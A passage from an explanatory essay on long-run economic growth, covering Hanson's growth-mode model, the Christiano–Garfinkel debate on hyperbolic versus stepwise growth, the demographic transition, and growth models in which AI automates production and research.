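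| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Doublings of output | a for the change into this mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Farming output grew about 250 times as fast as foraging output, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. The model's doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, but the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson explains that on this model the change to industry is still under way and growth is slowly approaching its full industrial rate.

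The fitted value of a is so low that four-fifths of the rise in the growth rate takes place between about 1800 and 2230. Hanson's favoured version of "separate revolutions" therefore includes four centuries of continuous acceleration. It also predicts growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020, halfway between the farming and industrial rates. Actual growth was lower, even with De Long's adjustment for new kinds of goods. The slow growth of recent decades is therefore a problem for this model as well as for the hyperbola.

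### How fast and how soon

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that the next jump will resemble earlier ones. Two jumps are a small sample, so he adds a third from biology, the change from the growth rate of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, to the foraging rate. If the industrial mode's 6.3-year doubling time shrank by the same factor as in one of these three jumps, the next doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on the jump.

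The close agreement depends on the choice of model. The sum of four exponentials gives doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 email about an early version of the work, Hanson expected a doubling time "between one month and four years".

The dates are even less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Using brain growth as the guide instead gives 2072, and another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

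Hanson also tested both models on data that ended in 1900. The four exponentials predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the change to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his estimates of timing are less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

He illustrates the forecast with a new growth mode that first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In the May 2000 version of the paper, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a very dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote that the history "weakly suggests" such a change. The second wording is fairer because the argument rests on three jumps.

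Hanson later looked for archaeological support for his model. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that growth should have sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. He welcomes evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had artefacts typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden cultural revolution 50,000 years ago. But a hyperbola also implies a gradual build-up, so the finds do not favour Hanson's model over a hyperbolic one.

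### Eras that slowed down, and a change of phase

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel calls Hanson's model the neatest alternative to the hyperbola, but he thinks growth within each era need not have been steady. Some historians say growth slowed during the foraging era and again during the farming era, each time until a breakthrough let it surge, which would make history a series of three S-curves. Garfinkel finds a less tidy non-hyperbolic account most likely, in which growth in each era was irregular but stayed below a rough maximum.

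One commenter extends the S-curve story to the present. If the number of possible transformative inventions is limited and people found most of them in the past 200 years, growth will fade as the remaining ones run out. Of these readings, this one most supports sceptics of rapid AI-driven change. But it assumes that few such inventions remain, which we cannot infer from the growth data.

Garfinkel leans towards a "phase transition", in which the way growth works changed over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Something that had held growth back may have disappeared, or a new feedback loop may have started. He points out that before fossil fuels, nearly all the energy for making and moving things came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store their energy or send it elsewhere. This put a soft ceiling on output per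 person that does not apply to an economy with coal and electricity.

He also argues that the Industrial Revolution was too local to fit Kremer's explanation. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China, which was similarly advanced and had perhaps 30 times as many people, made little technological progress. Institutions can also greatly affect growth without any difference in scale. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history.

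Christiano replies that a model with realistic noise allows for this. When the economy takes many centuries to double, chance can easily shift an industrial revolution by 500 years, and he thinks China would probably have had one within a few centuries of Europe. Garfinkel answers that few economic historians believe China was on course for one. By one set of estimates, its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepts that China's rapid population growth in this period was probably a blip, but he regards a gap of five centuries as small over 10,000 years. His position is therefore hard to refute with one country's industrial revolution.

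### Christiano and Garfinkel on what to assume

Since the early data are too poor to settle the question, much of the argument is about which account to believe before looking at the data. Christiano objects that three exponentials have more free parameters (numbers a modeller can adjust to match the data) than a hyperbola, so they ought to fit better even if they are wrong. Hanson's CES model has eight free parameters (three starting sizes, three growth rates and two values of a), while a simple hyperbola has three.

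The objection is about probability as well as elegance. If each of the five extra parameters could plausibly take ten values, the model has 100,000 times as many versions, and each starts with a correspondingly smaller share of the probability. If only one version matches history, it must make the data 100,000 times as likely as the hyperbola does for the two to end up equally probable. Another participant in the discussion found this only mildly persuasive, because knowledge of similar systems could outweigh it. But he agreed that "some S-curve-like shifts mattered" is much more probable than any particular set of three.

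Christiano adds that three exponentials fit the period after 1500 "terribly", although the data are best for that period. Hanson had run into the same problem, which is why he needed a fourth exponential or the CES formula. Garfinkel replies that a phase change lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, because new methods spread unevenly across the world. He also doubts that anyone knows the exact shape of the curve before 1800. His reply means that the poor fit doesn't count against the phase-change account, but also that this account, unlike the hyperbola, doesn't predict a definite curve.

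They also disagree about historians' accounts. Christiano argues that people consider the three-exponential model only because of "growth folklore", the common belief that farming and industry were sudden revolutions. He says Garfinkel cannot rely on this folklore to propose the model and then dismiss other long-run estimates as guesswork. Garfinkel calls the criticism fair but still gives the accounts some weight, because historians draw on much more than estimates of world output. He admits that their evidence is far from great and that they often contradict one another.

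Garfinkel lists seven ways farming societies differed from modern ones. Most output came from farms, energy came from plants, and goods and news travelled no faster than wind and animals could carry them. Nearly everyone was poor, uneducated and largely unfree. Many modern financial and political institutions did not exist, hostility to commerce was common, and organised research played almost no part in growth.

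Christiano thinks such a long list weakens the case for a jump. If seven things affect growth and each changes at a different time, growth rises in small steps that together look smooth. A sudden rise requires them to change at about the same time. Suppose each was equally likely to change at any time in the last 5,000 years, independently of the others. The chance that all seven changed within some 300-year period is then only about 1 in 3 million, so anyone who believes they did needs to explain the timing by a common cause.

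Garfinkel replies that people can observe several things changing together without knowing why, and that the seven were probably linked. He gives the example of the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade raised wages in England, and high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing. England also had unusually cheap coal to power them, and work in trade and manufacturing spread literacy and numeracy. Together, these conditions led to fossil-fuel technology and intensive research, which kept growth going after the gains from trade would have run out.

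A chain like this could make seven changes arrive together. But coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, and growth had already risen between 1500 and 1800. Christiano says he mostly wants to forecast this earlier rise, which Allen attributes largely to trade and American crops. Christiano is more willing to accept a jump at the start of farming, because farmed food could overtake foraged food.

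Another disagreement is about how to count the evidence. Christiano expects the chance of acceleration to depend on how many times output has doubled, not on how many years have passed. In Roodman's series, output doubled about nine times from 10,000 BCE to 1820 and nearly seven times from 1820 to 2019. Counting by doublings makes the uncertain early millennia matter less, which strengthens the case for hyperbolic growth. But it also gives more weight to the period since 1950, when output doubled almost four times without lasting acceleration. Christiano accepts that these decades make continued stagnation more likely than the simple model implies.

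### Roodman's reply

Roodman mostly sided with Christiano. He had reminded Garfinkel that B only has to exceed 0 for growth to be hyperbolic, so most of the hyperbolic reply would hold even without Kremer's estimate of 1.

But forecasting from a positive B has its own weakness. Garfinkel notes that when something has recently started growing much faster, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits acceptably. He suspects that extending such curves usually gives bad forecasts, because the speedup more often comes from a one-time change.

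Roodman also pointed out that separate revolutions do not rule out a singularity. If each growth mode is far faster than the last, the one after Hanson's next mode could arrive within days and double the economy in seconds.

The two models are close, according to a calculation from Hanson's table. Output doubled 8.9 times under foraging before its growth rate rose about 250-fold, or 7.9 doublings. It doubled 7.6 times under farming before its growth rate rose by another 7.2 doublings. In a hyperbola, B is the number of times the growth rate doubles for each doubling of output, and it averages about 0.9 across these two jumps. If modes kept following this pattern, each would last less than a hundredth as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into a finite time, which would make Hanson's history a hyperbola with steps in it.

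The calculation assumes that the modes form a series. The phase change Garfinkel describes had its own causes, so another need not follow on schedule. He still thinks that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%.

Roodman accepts that growth may have come in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that they have all ended, but he objects that he has seen no simple theory of them. In Hanson's equations, the seeds of every later mode are present from the start and take time to become large, whereas a good theory would explain how the state of the economy produces the next jump. Garfinkel mentions models that do this for the Industrial Revolution, including some in which an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is advanced enough. Hanson suggests a more general explanation, that a new mode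 becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If he is right, scale still causes growth to accelerate, but in steps.

### What depends on the choice

If growth has followed one long accelerating trend, we should expect it to accelerate again by default. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* describes a possible path in which the world economy takes 20 years to double, then 10, 5, 2 and 1, though he has little idea whether this will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. He argues that this is the most likely single path, though any specific path is improbable. Someone who believes in one long trend still has to explain the recent slowdown, but does not need to identify the next technology in advance.

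If growth came in separate revolutions, a forecast of acceleration needs a reason to think that AI is a change like farming or industry. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that growth has changed dramatically before on either reading of history, and that this is enough to reject the idea that predictions of transformative AI face a very high burden of proof. He thinks the argument is somewhat weaker if the revolutions were separate.

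Rapid growth in AI would not by itself show that a new growth mode had begun. Hanson notes that many parts of an economy grow much faster than the whole, but almost all slow down once the size of the total economy limits them. A new mode begins only when one of these parts keeps its pace as it becomes a large share of the economy. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. Once it made up 10% of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it would add 10. He thinks the real change would probably be less abrupt, because the automated sector would still depend on the rest of the economy.

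## Why the acceleration stopped at the demographic transition

### Population and output since 1950

World population grew by about 0.04% a year in the millennia before 1700. Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) says growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963, although its chart, which uses newer data, shows a peak of 2.2% in 1964. The rate in 2026 is about 0.83%, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which compiles United Nations figures. About 132 million people are born each year and 63 million die.

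The newest UN projections are in the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*. [Re]Group Weekly's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism* reports that budget cuts have delayed the next edition from 2026 to 2027. In the main projection, world population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly declines. The UN puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% ten years earlier.

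Women now have 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, but it can keep growing for decades after births fall to that level, because large earlier generations are still having children. This momentum accounts for 79% of the growth the UN expects by 2054.

The peak may come sooner, because the UN assumes that fertility will recover slightly in countries where women have fewer than two children, and recent births have often fallen short of its projections. China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, while the UN had expected 6.2, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). In the UN's low-fertility scenario, population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak in 2056, according to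 Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

The growth rate of world output also peaked in the 1960s. The table gives approximate yearly averages, based on Maddison's output estimates up to 2000, Roodman's series after that, and UN population data.

| Period | Output growth | Population growth | Difference (roughly, growth in income per person) |
|---|---|---|---|
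| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Growth has been slower since the pandemic. The UN estimates 2.8% for 2025 and forecasts 2.7% for 2026, according to NDTV's *UN Predicts World Economic Growth To Slip To 2.7% In 2026*. The UN's average for 2010 to 2019 is 3.2%. This is lower than the figure in the table because the UN converts currencies at market exchange rates, which give less weight to fast-growing poorer countries.

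Between the 1960s and the 2010s, output growth fell by 1.4 percentage points and population growth by 0.9, so slower population growth directly accounts for nearly two-thirds of the slowdown. But on a hyperbolic path, output growth would have kept rising, to about 7% by 2019 on Roodman's estimates. To explain why it did not, the hyperbolic reply also has to include the indirect effect that fewer additional people produce fewer additional ideas.

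### Why richer societies had fewer children

Kremer's simple model has no demographic transition. Whenever technology improves, population rises until income per person is back at subsistence.

A biological limit is one simple way to end this regime. Women can have only so many children, so population cannot grow by much more than 3% or 4% a year. Once technology raises output faster than that, income per person has to rise. This could explain how people escaped subsistence, but it implies that population would keep growing at its maximum rate, when population growth in fact fell by more than half.

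Another explanation begins with falling child mortality. In the standard account of the transition, which the UN Population Division uses, death rates fall first and birth rates fall some decades later, with rapid population growth in between. Parents who want two children to reach adulthood need fewer births once most children survive. This explains why couples would return to about two surviving children, roughly the average over most of history, but not why families in much of the world now have fewer than two.

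Economists can also build the demographic transition directly into their equations. In the demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model, as Roodman describes it, population grows faster as income per person rises but more slowly as technology advances, and the second effect eventually outweighs the first. The model can reproduce the fall in birth rates since the 1950s, but it does not explain why better technology would make parents want fewer children.

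Oded Galor and David Weil offered a reason in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000). In their model, parents care about how many children they have and how much those children will be able to earn. They must earn enough to live on before they can spend time raising children.

Suppose a couple needs 90% of its time to earn a subsistence income, and each child takes 5%. The couple can raise two children. If wages rise by 12.5%, subsistence takes only 80% of their time, and they can raise four. At low incomes in the model, higher wages therefore lead to more children, as Malthus expected.

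Above a certain income, parents in the model stop increasing the share of time they give to children and consume more instead. If this share stays at 20%, the number of children depends only on how much time each one takes. Without schooling, each child takes 5% of the couple's time, so they still have four. Educating a child takes another 5%, so if they decide to educate their children, they have two.

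In Galor and Weil's model, the acceleration causes its own end. A growing population produces ideas faster and faster, until technology is changing so quickly that parents respond by having fewer children and educating them more. Education is valuable then because educated people adapt better to new methods. They also improve technology faster, which makes education more valuable still.

The model also implies that another burst of technological progress would make education more valuable, so it would not bring back large families and could reduce births further. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura (1990) also emphasised education, but their economy can settle at either a low or a high income. Roodman notes that luck therefore matters in their model, whereas Galor and Weil's economy makes the transition once its population is large enough.

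Recent data fit the education story less well. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that most of the decline in fertility has been outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. They estimated a separate trend for each of 236 countries and found it falling in 219, with none levelling off. They argue that none of the usual mechanisms can explain this pattern and suggest "modernity itself", which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

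A defender of Galor and Weil could answer that poorer women started with larger families, so their birth rates had further to fall, and that education may now raise earnings in poor countries too. But the findings make it hard to believe in a fixed income above which getting richer stops speeding up population growth, since birth rates are falling fast in countries much poorer than Britain or the United States were when their populations were still growing quickly.

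Extra output once led to more people, but now it leads to no more, or to fewer. This change matters more to the hyperbolic reply than exactly what caused it.

### Why income per person kept growing

Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, even though growth might have been expected to fade once the loop broke. The usual explanation is Charles Jones's theory of semi-endogenous growth. The theory is "endogenous" because people inside the economy produce the new ideas, but only "semi" because long-run growth still depends on population, which the theory takes as given.

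When ideas get harder to find, progress can keep its pace only if the number of researchers grows. If researchers multiply faster than ideas get harder to find, progress speeds up. But faster progress also uses up the easier ideas faster, which slows progress down again. Growth settles at the rate where the two effects cancel, which gives Kremer's long-run condition with researchers in place of population:

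growth rate of technology = growth rate of researchers × ψ/(1−φ)

With ψ = 1 and the estimate of φ = −2.1 from modern research data, the multiple is 1/3.1, or about 0.32.

| Yearly growth in researchers | Long-run growth in technology |
|---|---|
| 5.3% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0% | 0% |

In simple versions of the theory, income per person grows at the same long-run rate as technology. Progress at 1.7% a year therefore requires the number of researchers to double about every 13 years.

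If growth in the number of researchers suddenly dropped from 5.3% to 1% a year, the rate of progress would fall gradually toward 0.3% a year. It would still be about 0.6% after 50 years and just under 0.5% after a century. If the number of researchers stopped growing altogether, the rate of progress would halve in 19 years and halve again in another 38.

World population has never grown at 5.3% a year. The number of researchers could grow that fast only because a rising share of people went into research, and Jones points out that the share cannot rise indefinitely. If population grows by 1% a year, the research share has to rise by about 4.3% a year. A share that starts at 1% would then reach 100% in about 110 years.

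Rising education is temporary in the same way. Each generation of workers was more productive than the last partly because it had spent longer at school, but years of schooling can't keep rising forever. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones estimated that education and the growing share of researchers accounted for about 80% of US growth in income per person between 1950 and 1993. By this accounting, population growth alone could sustain income growth of less than half a percent a year.

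Jones's account explains how growth could stay steady after the loop broke, but it relies on a coincidence that it gives no reason to expect. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. Part of the explanation is that Americans also use ideas from the rest of the world, where population growth was rising for most of that time. The rest has to come from research and education, which would have had to expand at about the right pace for two centuries to keep growth nearly constant.

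### Ideas from a shrinking population

Most growth models assume that population is constant or growing. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones asked what happens if population shrinks indefinitely. In standard models, living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears, a result he calls the Empty Planet. He calls the alternative, in which population and knowledge both keep growing, the Expanding Cosmos.

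If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year for ever, their total future work is only as much as today's researchers would do in 100 years. A finite amount of work produces a finite number of ideas. With ψ = 1, the final level of technology, as a multiple of today's, is

(1 + (1−φ) × g/η)^(1/(1−φ))

Here g is the current growth rate of technology, and η is the yearly rate at which the number of researchers shrinks. The table assumes g is 1.7%.

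| φ | Researchers shrink by 1% a year | Researchers shrink by 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 1.8 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 3.4 times | 90 times |

The UN projects that world population will be shrinking by about 0.1% a year in 2100. If that rate lasted, knowledge could still increase a great deal, at least with the higher φ. Faster decline would allow much less growth in knowledge, and with φ = −2.1 technology would never double.

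Jones also considered a government that tries to raise the birth rate to the best level for society. If the government waits too long, even the best policy from then on may lead to the Empty Planet. His result assumes that only people find ideas.

### A broken link that something else could repair

Davidson attributes the slowdown to the demographic transition, which broke the loop between output and ideas. In this explanation, researchers still produce ideas, but higher output no longer reliably leads to more researchers. A richer society can send more people to university, but its population no longer grows with its income. Industrial machines could not make up for this because they replaced physical labor, not research. If machines could do research, as AI might, higher output could again lead to more researchers.

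A shortage of new inventors cannot explain why output growth slowed in the 1970s, even though population growth and output growth both peaked in the 1960s. People born at the peak turned 30 in the mid-1990s, so the number of potential inventors kept growing quickly for decades after the birth rate began to fall. Much of the fast output growth before the 1970s came from countries such as Japan that were catching up with the United States, and it ended as they caught up.

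The weakening link between output and population growth explains the long-run record better than it explains the slowdown of the 1970s. If higher output had kept leading to faster population growth, output growth would have risen well above its 1960s rate, and population would have had to grow faster too. In the leading economies, the link had been weakening since the nineteenth century, as the fall in US population growth shows. This is consistent with the steady growth of income per person there.

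This explanation also requires φ to be no higher than 1. If φ is higher, each idea makes further ideas so much easier to find that technology accelerates even with a constant number of researchers. Roodman's long-run fit is consistent with a φ below 1, but if his central estimate of 1.2 is right, the slowdown would need another explanation.

### The top of one large S-curve

Sceptics can read the same population figures as an S-curve. Our World in Data expects population, which quadrupled last century, not to double in this one. It describes the end of rapid growth as a new equilibrium in which low birth rates replace high death rates as the check on growth.

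A logistic curve with a ceiling of 10.3 billion fits world population in recent decades well. If we choose its growth rate so that it passes through 5 billion in 1987 and 8 billion in 2022, it reaches 9 billion in about 2040, while the UN expects 2037. The same curve fits badly when extended back to earlier periods.

| Rise in population | Actual time | Time on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 122 years (1805–1927) | 22 years |
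| 2 to 5 billion | 60 years (1927–1987) | 37 years |
| 5 to 8 billion | 35 years (1987–2022) | 35 years (matched) |

The growth rate of world population rose for centuries before it fell, which never happens on a logistic curve, so one such curve cannot describe the whole history. A sceptic can still say that population accelerated and is now levelling off, and that any S-shaped path is enough for the objection. That describes the population data fairly, but the sceptic then gives up the familiar explanation that growth slows because resources run short, since people are having fewer children while food and income per person are higher than ever.

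Population may not level off in the future, either. A population with fewer than two children per couple keeps shrinking. The upper half of the population curve is mostly a projection, which the UN has already revised.

The percentage growth of world output has fallen since the 1960s, but the yearly additions have kept getting larger, from about $0.5 trillion in the 1960s to about $2 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Output therefore shows no sign of having passed the midpoint of a logistic S-curve.

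Jones's Empty Planet offers the sceptic a better mechanism. If people are the only source of ideas and their number shrinks, income per person levels off. As long as only people can do research, the S-curve view therefore makes the same forecast as the view that the demographic transition broke the link between output and population growth. The two views differ over what would happen if something else, such as AI, could do research.

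### A temporary departure from acceleration

Standard growth models produce steady growth only by assuming it. Roodman shows that if population and technology also depend on reinvested output, as capital already does in those models, growth either accelerates or slows unless B is exactly zero.

He therefore finds it "hard to completely rule out" that steady growth is a roughly century-long departure from acceleration. He says the same of a transition to growth that keeps slowing, so his argument supports a return to acceleration less strongly than it might seem to.

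It also depends on how far B is from zero. Income per person in the United States has risen about 29-fold in 200 years. If its growth rate had depended on the level of income with a B of 0.1, that rate would have risen by only about 40% over that time, say from 1.4% to 2% a year. In noisy data, growth with a slightly positive or slightly negative B could easily look steady. So nearly steady growth need not be unusual, even if exactly steady growth may be unlikely in theory.

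The larger difficulty with calling this departure from hyperbolic growth temporary is that population recovers after a plague, but no comparable recovery is under way in birth rates. In the 24 countries where women average fewer than 1.4 children and population has already peaked, the UN puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1%. For acceleration to resume, something other than larger families will probably have to restore the feedback that drove it.

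### Evidence that could decide between them

Data since 1950 cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the research workforce kept growing throughout. The most informative test would be a long slowdown in that workforce's growth. If growth in the leading economies then fell roughly in proportion, that would support the broken-link explanation. But Jones's theory implies a gradual fall, so the evidence could take decades to appear, and recessions or policy changes could obscure it.

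With a constant φ, a steadily growing research workforce can keep progress going indefinitely. But if the world were approaching a ceiling on ideas, φ itself would fall. Each doubling of technology would then reduce research productivity by more than the last, and progress would slow even if the number of researchers kept growing at the same rate. The estimate of −2.1 is an average over many years, so it cannot show whether φ is falling.

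If growth in the leading economies accelerated while the research workforce was stagnant and no machines were replacing researchers, that would be good evidence that steady growth had been temporary, and it would suggest that φ is above 1. World output growth is a poor measure here because it also rises when poorer countries catch up, as it did after 2000.

Our World in Data notes that fertility first falls with development and then rises again, though it is unclear whether it will rise above two children per woman. If it did, and kept rising with income, part of the old link between income and population growth would return. Yearly figures can mislead because births drop when women postpone having children, even if each woman eventually has as many as before. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, therefore distinguishes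 yearly birth rates from the number of children each generation of women has over a lifetime. A lasting recovery would have to appear in the lifetime figures, which are complete only when a generation is past childbearing age.

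## Under what conditions AI would restart the loop

The loop could restart without a recovery in birth rates if output were invested in chips and robots, and the AI systems running on them came up with new ideas.

### Labour that output can buy

Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, unlike land, because firms can reinvest some of their earnings in more of them. Labour was accumulable while food limited population, but stopped being so with the demographic transition. Davidson argues that AI able to do any job would make labour accumulable again, and he expects that growth would then, by default, accelerate as it did before. He adds that artificial wombs or detailed computer emulations of human brains could have the same effect.

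In an example from Karnofsky's essay *The Duplicator*, 100 people produce 100 units of goods a year, every 10 units are enough to make one more copy of a person, and a year's ideas raise productivity by 5%. Output grows by 15.5% in the first year. If ideas increase in proportion to people and get no harder to find, growth reaches about 38% in the tenth year. If ideas get harder to find at the rate estimated from modern research data (φ = −2.1), growth still rises, but only to about 20%.

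### When machines do all the production

In the simplest model of full automation, output depends only on technology A and the stock of machines K, which includes AI systems and robots:

Y = A × K

If society reinvests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its machines wears out each year, then

growth rate of K = s × A − δ

In today's economy, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains unless there are more people to use them. Davidson's example is laptops, which stop adding to output once everyone has one. In this model, machines also do the work of people, so doubling the machines doubles output.

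Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, society reinvests 25% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The economy grows at 3.3% a year, about as fast as it does now. If technology then doubles, growth in machines rises to 11.7%, and if it doubles again, to 28.3%. At today's rate of technological progress, about 1.7% a year, those two doublings would take about 80 years. Growth keeps rising in this model but never reaches infinity on a finite date, because technology grows only exponentially.

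The initial growth rate would depend on how much an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be for the economy to grow 30% a year without technological progress. They use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and they put the cost of an AI system that can do the same at about $15,000. If such a system were as productive as the average American worker, the economy would grow 30% a year once society invested 20% of its output, a share Western countries have often invested.

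In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a tenfold rise in the cost of an AI worker cuts growth by a factor of five. At $150,000 per worker, the same investment would give only about 6% growth a year, even before any machines wore out. The $15,000 estimate covers only computing and electricity, and assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that far less than 30% of machines wear out each year, which is questionable for AI chips because firms may replace them after a few years. Delays in building the machines matter less, since spreading the investment over a few years reduces growth only slightly.

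A fixed input, such as land, changes the result. Suppose land has a 10% share of production and capital has 40%, the number of human workers is constant, and technology makes machines 2% better each year. Output then grows by 1.3% a year in the long run. If machines take over all human work, capital's share rises to 90% and growth rises to 18% a year. Growth then stays at that rate, so full automation raises it once but doesn't make it keep accelerating. Davidson describes a similar 2001 model by Robin Hanson, in which computers double in productivity every two years. When they take over all labour, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year.

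Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) reviews several strands of this literature and finds that automating production alone has a dramatic effect across a range of models, because machines can then make more machines. For growth to keep accelerating despite a fixed input, machines must also improve technology.

### When machines also do the research

Now let machines do all the research as well. The equation is the one used for Kremer's model, with machines in place of people:

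dA/dt = g × A^φ × K

With φ = −2, each doubling of technology makes the next percentage gain eight times as hard to achieve. Technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the stock of machines grows three times as fast. Ignoring wear, that stock grows at the rate s × A, so every improvement in technology makes it grow faster. Eventually the stock grows more than three times as fast as technology, and technology's growth then speeds up too.

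In the long run, machines grow four times as fast as technology and output grows five times as fast. The growth rate of output is proportional to technology, so it rises as the one-fifth power of output. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 0.2, which leads to a finite-time singularity. The general formula is B = 1/(3 − φ), which is positive for any φ below 3, so growth in this model eventually accelerates however hard ideas become to find.

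A fixed input makes the model less extreme. If its share of production is ρ, then

Y = A × K^(1−ρ)

Two effects now compete. A 1% improvement in technology allows 1/ρ % more machines before their growth rate falls back to what it was. The same improvement makes further ideas harder to find, so research needs (1 − φ)% more machines to keep its pace. Growth accelerates if the first number is larger than the second, which means

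ρ × (1 − φ) < 1

With 1 − φ at 3.1, the fixed input's share, ρ, must be below about 32% for growth to accelerate. Kremer's model has the same threshold for land, because machines here replace the people in his model. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the threshold by adding up returns. Doubling the machines raises output by 1 − ρ doublings, and doubling research effort raises technology by 0.32 doublings. Growth accelerates if these two numbers add up to more than one.

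Davidson uses 10% as a cautious figure for the fixed input's share, well below the threshold. But the condition only determines whether growth accelerates, and the acceleration could be very slow. The table assumes that φ = −2.1, that there is no wear, and that machines and technology have settled into their long-run pattern.

| Fixed input's share | B | Years for growth to rise from 3% to 30% | Years from 10% to 30% |
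|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 153 | 34 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 208 | 46 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 354 | 79 |
| 30% | 0.02 | about 1,800 | about 400 |

All these values of B are far below Roodman's historical estimate of 0.55. If φ is 0.5 instead, a fixed share of 10% gives a B of 0.39, and the first wait falls from 208 years to 77. Meeting the condition is therefore not enough for explosive growth this century, which also requires either that AI workers be cheap enough to raise growth sharply as soon as they arrive, or that ideas be much easier to find than modern research data suggest.

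### Roodman's version, in which research uses output

Roodman also built a model with no randomness in which every input except natural resources depends on output. Technology, capital, population and education each receive a share of output and decay without it. Roodman notes that the power law he fitted to world output is a special case of the standard models economists teach.

In Roodman's model, a small difference in starting conditions can determine whether an economy takes off or declines. In one simulation, population starts at 1 and the other inputs at 0.03117, and the economy stagnates for a long time before exploding around 1800. When the other inputs start at 0.03107, it decays into poverty. Roodman chose 0.03117 to produce a takeoff around 1800, so the date is not evidence for the model. But the simulations show that a single set of equations can produce both a long standstill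 and a sudden takeoff.

His research equation has a different input from Kremer's:

dA/dt = s × A^(φ_A) × Y

Research here uses output rather than people or machines directly, as when a laboratory buys equipment. Output already contains technology, so φ_A is one less than φ. Roodman's long-run estimate of φ_A is 0.2, which corresponds to the φ of 1.2 given earlier in Kremer's notation. He also repeated the calculation of Bloom and colleagues with research spending measured in consumer prices and got a φ_A of −3.0, or a φ of −2.0, close to their −2.1.

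The condition for acceleration becomes ρ × (1 − φ_A) < 1, where ρ is the fixed input's share. With φ_A = −3.0, ρ must be below 25%. This limit is lower than the earlier 32% because research now uses goods, and some of the fixed input goes into making them. If the fixed input's share is 10%, Roodman finds that growth accelerates for any φ_A above −9.

Davidson uses this model to ask what ended the historical acceleration. If labour does not respond to output and capital's share is 40%, growth settles at a steady rate for any φ_A below −0.67. If labour does respond, growth accelerates for any φ_A above −9. The estimate of −3.0 lies between these limits, so with research as hard as it is today, growth is steady when output cannot produce labour and explosive when it can. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that the acceleration ended because the link between output and population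 broke, and that AI could restore it.

Roodman's long-run estimate of 0.2 does not fit this account, but Davidson thinks the lack of acceleration in growth for more than a century is strong evidence against such a high value today. He suggests the estimate may partly reflect one-off improvements in institutions. Applied only to data since 1000 CE, Roodman's method gives −1.3, which is between the limits.

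### How much of the work AI would have to do

All these results assume that machines can do all the work. When they can do only part of it, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another.

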